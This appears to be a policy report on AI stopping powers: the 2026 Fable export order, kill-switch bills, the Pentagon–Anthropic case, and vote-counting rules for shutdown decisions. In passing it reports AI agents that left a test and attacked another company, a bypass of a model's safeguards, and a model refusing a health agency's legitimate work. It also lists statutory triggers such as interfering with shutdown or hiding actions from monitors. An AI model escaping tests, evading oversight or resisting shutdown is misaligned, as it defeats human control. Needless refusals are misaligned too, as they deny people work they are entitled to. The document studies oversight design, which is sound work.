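CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the withdrawal also hurt people who were using the models to defend networks, and angered Europeans. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. On the public evidence, the withdrawal was probably a false stop, or at least far broader than the danger required.

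### A power without a standard

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, probably the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send one company a letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

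The rules fit a model badly if customers use it over the internet, because the customers receive its answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the model. American export law has not usually covered foreigners' remote use of software, but in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend it that far. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review is more sceptical than Rozenshtein. Someone with access to a model might be able to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay compares this to laboriously extracting secrets from a finished program, where the possibility of extraction does not make supplying the program an export of those secrets.

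Rozenshtein's main criticism is that the order was a "standardless export letter", which would be a problem even if it was lawful. Without a standard, Anthropic could not know in advance how serious a weakness had to be before the government would act, or what repair the government would accept. A court would also have had little basis for judging the decision.

Without a standard, it is also hard to rule out a political motive. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In August a federal court in California found that one of the government's earlier measures against the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, although an appeals court upheld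 a parallel measure in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). None of this proves that the June order was retaliation, but a published standard applied to every developer would have made the suspicion easier to test.

Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company repeated that it wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

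The way the order ended may also encourage officials to issue another. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments, promising officials early access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Some of these changes probably make the public safer, but they also show officials that a stop can win concessions even when the evidence for it is weak.

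### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model in the same weeks at the government's request, but did so under protest. The Guardian, which Perez cites, reported on 26 June that the company was staggering the release and on 9 July that the model was out.

The government had no clear legal power to insist. An executive order of 2 June had recognised the risks of advanced models but did not authorise compulsory approval before their release. Officials relied on voluntary testing agreements, which began with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. But the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market, so refusing would have looked risky to OpenAI. A government can therefore get a company to stop without ordering it to, and the company then has no formal decision to appeal.

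A delay before release costs less than a withdrawal, because no customer depends on the model yet. It also protects only against dangers that come with release. Officials had asked for the delay because of concerns about hacking, but a later release date could do nothing about the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test. (Two members of Congress identify the model involved as GPT-5.6 Sol.)

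### What Congress and California propose

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers commercial systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them to take these steps.

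California has moved towards a similar power. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order asking state agencies how to require a kill switch, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order did not impose one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

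| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The Commerce Department | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | State officials |
| On what finding | A national security concern, without details | A "covered incident" has occurred | An emergency in which the company will not act |
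| How the company can contest it | In practice, talks with the government | A petition to the secretary, then a federal appeals court | For the legislature to decide |
| How operation resumes | The department lifts the controls | No procedure | For the legislature to decide |

The Kill Switch Act's conditions are public, but some are much easier to meet than others. A covered incident includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Officials who had to wait for that would usually act too late. But the definition also includes a system that interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. That last condition could cover a lot of ordinary misbehaviour. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, so a minor fault should not lead to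 a full shutdown, but the secretary is the first to judge what is proportionate.

Lieu and Moran say the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable order and the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is unclear whether the text covers either incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Amazon's researchers found the Fable bypass by testing the model, and nobody had reported any harm from it. OpenAI's agents were also taking part in a test, although a court might decide that the exclusion no longer applied once they left the test environment and attacked another company.

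Reporting would often be too slow for the government to stop an attack in progress. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion, so the government might have heard about it almost three weeks after it was over. The Californian panel wants to shorten the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

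A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Refusing to comply could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, that is nearly 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology.

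Only the developer or other company that receives the order can petition. A hospital or bank that relies on the model would get a notice where feasible, but would have no right to object.

The bill requires the company to preserve the model and its records, and the secretary to verify the stop and report to Congress. It has no rule for ending the stop. This omission is serious because an official who lets a model restart may be blamed if something goes wrong, while the company and its customers bear the losses from each extra day offline. Perez points out that Fable and Mythos were restored in stages that depended on evidence, a process that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. Congress could have copied that process from the June episode.

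Three other federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. Transformer compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 among recent proposals to require kill switches. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

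The choice between approval and an emergency order affects which mistake officials are likely to make. If a model needs approval, it stays unreleased while an unsure official waits, so a cautious regulator would tend to cause false stops. Under the Kill Switch Act, which relies on emergency orders, the model keeps running during the wait, and the same caution would tend to cause missed stops.

California's proposal has a better safeguard against hasty orders, since the company would get the first chance to act. It would also give officials more evidence. The state would license independent auditors and might assign them to companies, instead of letting each company hire its own. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. However, under the proposal, officials may lose time establishing that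 a company is refusing to act, particularly if the company says it is still investigating.

### Could someone attack or abuse the switch?

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a mandated switch a backdoor, a weakness that engineers build in on purpose. The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with guaranteed access for the government, in 1993, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The article warns that as power grids, water systems and banks come to rely on AI agents, a compulsory off switch would give attackers a way to disable all of them.

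The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it seems, because the chip gave the government its own access to encrypted communications, whereas the Kill Switch Act leaves the switch with the company and lets the government order the company to use it. Anthropic was already able to withdraw Fable within hours without such a law. For models that run on a developer's own servers, the bill would mostly require companies to maintain a shutdown ability they already need.

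An attacker could still steal an administrator's password or forge an order, and the bill contains no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. General Power had a similar fear about a destruct mechanism for missiles. The danger would be greatest for a model that many essential services depend on. The bill does require the secretary to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to slow a system down or move its users to a backup or an older version first.

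The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A shutdown order would then be useless unless the company had controls the system couldn't reach. This is a much better reason to design the switch carefully than to have none.

The harder objection is that governments could abuse this power for political ends. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who gets to use such a switch, and on what evidence, and describes export control as the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill's sponsors reply that the government needs "clear authority and process", and that in June the Commerce Department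 had to use an export law "awkwardly". One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares the ability to shut agents down to good brakes, which allow cars to go fast, and adds that customers will trust developers who have it.

The sponsors are right that rejecting the bill would not protect companies from political stops, because the government has already found a way to impose one under export law. But the bill would leave that law unchanged, so an administration that could not show a covered incident might still send another letter, with no deadline for reconsideration and no report to Congress. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to restrict the export power as well as pass the bill.

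CyberScoop doubts that other governments will want American agents if Washington can order them offline. The June order confirmed that it can, and Europeans were already looking for alternatives to American technology. A statute with published conditions might reassure foreign customers a little, though it would give them no part in the decision.

### Britain's position

Britain is in a weaker position because most of the leading developers are American. Its government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. Hale (2026) reported the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, under a headline warning that American systems would overrun the country anyway. The reasoning is presumably that a British switch could not stop an American company's model elsewhere. That is a fair point about a global shutdown, but a British regulator could still order a hospital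 or data centre in Britain to stop using a dangerous system.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

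The two positions are compatible if the government thinks only an international arrangement would work. But in the meantime, the call for human control gives no British official a new power to stop a system. The EU and Korea have at least written some stopping powers into law.

### When a government would stop too readily, and when too late

Governments are most likely to stop AI systems too readily when the stop would mostly hurt one company and officials would be blamed for an attack. Both were true of Fable. The officials who acted had to answer for national security, not for Anthropic's sales or its customers' work, and the company was out of favour with part of the administration. They may also have thought the order would be easy to reverse, though it was not reversed for nearly three weeks.

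A government would probably be much slower to stop several leading developers at once. The same administration that withdrew Fable was trying to speed up AI development to compete with China, according to Kuang. In November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A government that dislikes general rules can still value the freedom to act against one company. Even in June, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban might have reduced confidence in the whole American industry.

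A government is even more likely to act too late if it uses the system itself, or if nobody outside the developer can see the problem. It also depends on the company to carry out an order, since American officials can't count on being able to cut off the electricity quickly. It may therefore hesitate to give a defiant company an order it couldn't enforce.

California is partly an exception to this pattern. It is home to some of the largest AI companies, yet its governor wants the power to shut their systems down. Newsom backed the idea only after the summer's incidents had alarmed the public. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause. Newsom also leaves office in January, and many people expect him to run for president, so he can gain from the proposal without having to use the power. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety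 Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

Public alarm can overcome a government's wish to protect its industry, but alarm usually follows an incident. Officials who respond mainly to alarm will tend to miss the first serious case and then be too quick to stop the next similar system.

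## Would the businesses and armed forces that run AI systems accept being stopped?

Operators mostly accept stops they control but resist ones that others can impose on them. The Pentagon requires that its own troops be able to deactivate its autonomous weapons, but it excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the company might disable or change an AI model during a military operation. Civilian operators usually have less power to refuse a stop, and they sometimes stop more than they have to, as the robotaxi company Waymo did in November 2026.

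### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its remaining limits and let the armed forces and their contractors have Claude "for all lawful uses".

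Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon's spokesman denied that it wanted either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could forbid these uses than about whether the military should pursue them.

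The restrictions were only terms in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use, so it claimed authority over two uses it could not stop.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, reported a demand that went further. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. To a commander, this would look much like a permissive action link, the code lock on a nuclear weapon, with the code held by someone outside the military.

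On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Either penalty would have ended the company's say over how the military used Claude. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

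### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

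Nobody in the California case disputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon is running it. The model changes only when a new version replaces it completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version first. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company told the appeals court in Washington the same thing in April.

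The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that the company might secretly corrupt new versions of the model. The judge, Rita Lin, replied that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could do that if they wanted to. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can inspect.

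Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law behind this designation concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the appeals court in Washington could review it. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. The majority used broad dictionary meanings, and *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic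 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, notes that "deny" came to mean only "to decline to grant or allow".

| | California court, August | Washington appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's hold over Claude | None once the Pentagon is running it | It shapes each new version |
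| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority of the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Their answer on the kill switch therefore did not depend on whether one existed.

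They have a point about the long run. A supplier that stops providing new versions, or trains the next one to refuse certain work, can gradually take away something the military has come to depend on. But the Pentagon could presumably keep the old version running while it looked for a replacement, and this reasoning is no evidence that Anthropic could halt Claude during a battle. By changing suppliers, the Pentagon would get a company that has accepted its terms, but that company would have the same technical power, because every developer trains its own models.

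Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage", so she read the word as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She thought Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that wants to keep some power to refuse now has a reason not to say so, which would leave the military knowing less about its suppliers.

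On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its lawyer had told the judges in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

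In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

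### Why armed forces want their own stop and nobody else's

The best argument against giving suppliers the power to stop AI systems comes from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case. AFPI argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. It adds that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

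A supplier would also be badly placed to decide when to stop a system. Anthropic cannot read the military's requests to Claude, so it wouldn't know whether a stop would prevent a wrongful strike or leave troops without information they were waiting for. The risk to troops is realistic. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, cites reports that Claude worked inside the Pentagon's Maven targeting system during the war with Iran. The system reportedly let the military strike targets faster than people alone could have. Losing it suddenly would have slowed operations, perhaps at a time that suited the enemy.

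Judges are reluctant to interfere in such cases. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic while the case went on. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

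Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, backed the request for a rehearing. These former officials no longer have operations to keep running, so their support fits the idea that people's jobs shape which side they lean toward. But they could oppose the designation without wanting a supplier to have the power to stop the AI.

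The Pentagon does want to be able to stop its weapons itself. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon's controls to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator before continuing. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons that use AI, call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

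These rules are delegative because they give the power to stop the weapon to the people using it. They also contain something close to "fail safe", since a weapon that exceeds its limits has to end the attack even if nobody tells it to.

The hardest case is a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest military argument for autonomy, because an enemy will jam radio links and a drone that depends on them would become useless. But once the link is lost, the operator can't stop or recall an autonomous drone, just when the risk of an unintended attack is highest. Any protection then has to come from limits that engineers built in beforehand.

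Even with a working link, operators may not use the stop in time. People who supervise a fast automated system tend to trust it too much, and the group warns that they can end up approving its decisions without checking them. It proposes that a person should have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, except in urgent defence or when a commander waives the rule. Five seconds is enough to notice an obvious mistake, but probably not to check whether a building is still a military target. The waiver would also leave the decision to commanders, who have the most reason to hurry.

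### What a sudden stop does to civilian operators

When Trump ordered the removal of Claude without warning on 27 February, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted military use to stop suddenly. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the model, even though it had described Anthropic as a threat. Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the change required.

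Several civilian agencies cut access to Claude at once. The office that manages federal personnel blocked it, and the health department announced that it would disable its version. On the following Monday, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, it would have done this before the announcement. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told teams to pause any work it was funding that used Claude, so the work stopped along with the model.

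These agencies obeyed a president who could dismiss their leaders, so their quick compliance is little evidence of whether they thought the stop was wise. A private company given the same order might have asked for more time.

A stop can also affect only part of a service. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Presumably a safeguard written for the general public had blocked legitimate work on disease as dangerous. For the agency's staff this was a false stop, even though nobody had decided to stop them. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

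Businesses face the same risk with less influence over the supplier. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Customers had already seen how fast it could happen, over a few hours in June, when Fable was withdrawn. A firm that has built a model into its customer service or software may be able to switch to another, but it has to test the replacement first, and it may have lost the staff who used to do the work.

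Some businesses may stop using a model even when no order applies to them. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that Pentagon contractors assess whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that used Claude only for non-military work would have to prove that it kept Claude out of its military work, and dropping the product may be cheaper.

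### Waymo's freeway pause

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

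California had no power over freeways in other states, so Waymo didn't have to pause freeway rides there, but it probably had good reasons to. If the cars share the same software, they could mishandle a closed freeway in Arizona as easily as one in California, and another incident might have cost Waymo far more than the lost rides. The pause was also fairly cheap, because the cars stayed on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

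The nationwide pause is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because it came only after the state had acted. Waymo presumably knew what its cars had done at least as soon as the state did, and it had already paused and resumed freeway rides once that year. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

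Stopping the cars may itself lead to more injuries. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. That figure covers all its driving, and its record on freeways might be worse. But if the figure holds there too, a long pause that sends passengers back to ordinary cars could injure more people than it protects. An operator with this kind of record can make a serious argument against a stop, and a regulator will find it hard to tell whether the operator is using that argument as an excuse.

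Waymo develops the driving system it runs, so it could pause one kind of trip without asking a supplier, and no supplier could switch off its other trips. A company that rents its model may not be able to pause just one use of it.

### What operators know, and which stops they would resist

Operators know best what would happen if a system stopped right now. Hospital staff know whether an operation is under way, and a commander knows whether a unit is relying on the next report. Operators are also likely to see local harm first, which is presumably why EU law requires them to suspend use of a dangerous system.

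But the organizations that run AI systems can't easily tell whether a fault is theirs alone or is affecting every customer at once, and some don't even know what they are running. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced a bill in September for federal standards on controlling AI agents, complained that agents are loose in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them".

Businesses and armed forces would probably accept a narrow stop if they had a fallback ready, especially if they could choose when it happened. They would fight a sudden stop ordered by an outsider who bears none of the losses, and they would resist most where they have no substitute for the system. Contractors ordered to separate permitted uses of Claude from forbidden ones may drop it altogether, simply because a partial stop is harder to carry out. Anthropic similarly withdrew Fable from everyone in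 June.

Operators have the least reason to stop an AI system when it is doing what they chose to use it for. Anthropic's two restrictions were about uses of this kind. If the military decided to use Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, and the system worked as intended, its operators would see no fault to correct. The Pentagon says mass surveillance is already illegal, but Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. If he is right, giving only the operator the power to stop the system would not protect the people under surveillance.

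## How many people should have to agree before a system is stopped?

Developers, governments and operators may each stop AI systems too late or too readily, so lawmakers might share the power among several holders and require a set number to agree before a system is stopped. Requiring too many votes keeps a dangerous system running while people argue, but requiring only one lets a nervous or dishonest person shut down a hospital's software. In a simple model with five holders, a two-vote rule works well across a wide range of assumed harms, but only if the five judge independently, which they may not do in practice.

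### Counting votes

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes it makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares hierarchies, which accept a project only if every level approves it, with polyarchies, which accept it if any one member does. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) compares both with committees, which accept a project if at least k of their n members approve. The same mathematics works if the "project" is stopping an AI system.

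Suppose that each of n holders votes to stop a dangerous system with probability p and a harmless one with probability q, and that nobody's vote affects anyone else's. A missed stop happens when fewer than k people vote to stop a dangerous system:

P(missed stop) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), adding up j = 0 to k − 1

A false stop happens when k or more people vote to stop a harmless one:

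P(false stop) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), adding up j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n.

Suppose five people hold the power to stop a system, and each votes to stop a dangerous one 70% of the time and a harmless one 5% of the time. Under a two-vote rule, the group fails to stop a dangerous system if nobody votes to stop it (0.3^5, or 0.2%) or only one person does (5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4, or 2.8%), for a total of about 3.1%.

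Choosing between the rules also requires knowing how common dangerous systems are and how much worse a missed stop is than a false one. If 1% of cases are dangerous and a missed stop is R times as bad as a false one, the average loss per case is 0.01 × R × P(missed stop) + 0.99 × P(false stop). The best rule has the smallest average loss.

| Votes needed out of five | Missed stops | False stops | Values of R for which this rule is best |
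|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 22.6% | About 710 to 31,500 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.3% | About 16 to 710 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.1% | About 0.4 to 16 |
| 4 | 47.2% | 0.003% | About 0.008 to 0.4 |
| 5 | 83.2% | Almost none | Below about 0.008 |

Requiring three votes to stop a system is best if a missed stop is 10 times as bad as a false one, two votes if it is 100 times as bad, and one vote if it is 10,000 times as bad. Above about 31,500 times, the best number is zero, which means nobody should be running the system at all.

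Even a good rule would mostly stop harmless systems, because dangerous ones are rare. Out of 10,000 systems, the two-vote rule would stop about 97 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 224 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 70% of its stops would be mistakes.

These inputs are only illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured how often developers, officials or operators would vote to stop a dangerous AI system or a harmless one, what share of cases is dangerous, or how much worse a missed stop is than an unnecessary one.

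Fortunately, the answer doesn't depend on knowing the costs precisely. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived the best k directly. If d is the share of cases that are dangerous, it is the following number, rounded up:

[ln((1 − d) / (d × R)) + n × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))] ÷ ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

For R = 100, this gives 1.52, so two votes are required. With these values of p and q, the loss from a missed stop has to rise about 44-fold to justify requiring one fewer vote. A rough estimate of the losses is therefore often enough.

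### When one person can act alone

If one vote is enough to stop a system, the most alarmed voter decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group acts too often under such a rule, even if every member is unbiased and wants what is best for all. If each of n people independently has a probability q of wrongly voting to stop a harmless system, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − q)^n. When q is 5%, that chance is 22.6% for five people and 64% for twenty.

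The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block an action, because the most reluctant member then decides. Requiring all five to agree gives each of them a veto over the stop, so the group fails to stop 83% of dangerous systems.

A rule that sounds moderate can also give individuals a veto. If any two of five people can order a stop, they miss 3.1% of dangerous systems. If two particular officials must both sign, they miss 51%, because both vote to stop a dangerous system only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). False stops fall only from 2.3% to about 0.25%. A law that requires "two signatures" should therefore specify how many people are entitled to give them.

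Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a majority vote and a higher standard of evidence for anyone who can act alone. They also consider letting the tallest person decide for the group. This removes the bias, but the decision is then only as accurate as one member's judgment. In the example above, that person would miss 30% of dangerous systems and stop 5% of harmless ones.

The curse doesn't always justify requiring more votes, though. If a missed stop does 10,000 times as much harm as a false one, the one-vote rule is best even though it stops more than a fifth of harmless systems. The curse also applies to the decision to run a system. If many companies could each launch a dangerous AI system, the most optimistic one would probably do so. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argued that existing institutions usually keep the problem manageable,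 and that it is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought future AI would fit all three categories.

Acting alone has also often turned out well, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. A blog post called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and argues that people are already under strong pressure to conform. This is a serious objection in the case of stopping machines. Any rider at the station near Boston could have stopped the escalator, but nobody did for more than twenty minutes. If people wait for somebody else to act, p falls as n rises, so adding holders may not help.

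### Holders who make the same mistakes

The next table shows what happens to the example if its other assumptions fail. Each cell gives missed stops and then false stops.

| | One vote needed | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent holders | 0.2%, 22.6% | 3.1%, 2.3% | 16.3%, 0.1% |
| In one case in five, all five repeat the same report | 6.2%, 19.1% | 8.5%, 2.8% | 19.0%, 1.1% |
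| Four holders copy their chief's vote half the time | 5.4%, 14.1% | 16.9%, 5.1% | 27.0%, 3.6% |
| One vote in five arrives too late | 1.6%, 18.5% | 12.1%, 1.5% | 38.9%, 0.1% |
| An attacker controls one vote | 0.8%, 100% | 8.4%, 18.5% | 34.8%, 1.4% |

Holders who share an employer may vote the way their chief does. Each of them is still right as often as before, but the group is much less accurate. If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false one, the best rule changes from requiring two votes to stop the system to requiring one. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives a way to convert this kind of influence into an ordinary correlation between votes.

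Putting the holders in different organisations only partly protects against shared mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never speak to each other still make correlated mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or methods. For example, a regulator, a hospital and a developer could make the same mistake if they all read the developer's logs.

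*Odds Law* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much correlation reduces the effective number of voters. If any two votes have a correlation of γ, the share of votes from n voters varies about as much as it would from n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. Five holders with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to only about ten.

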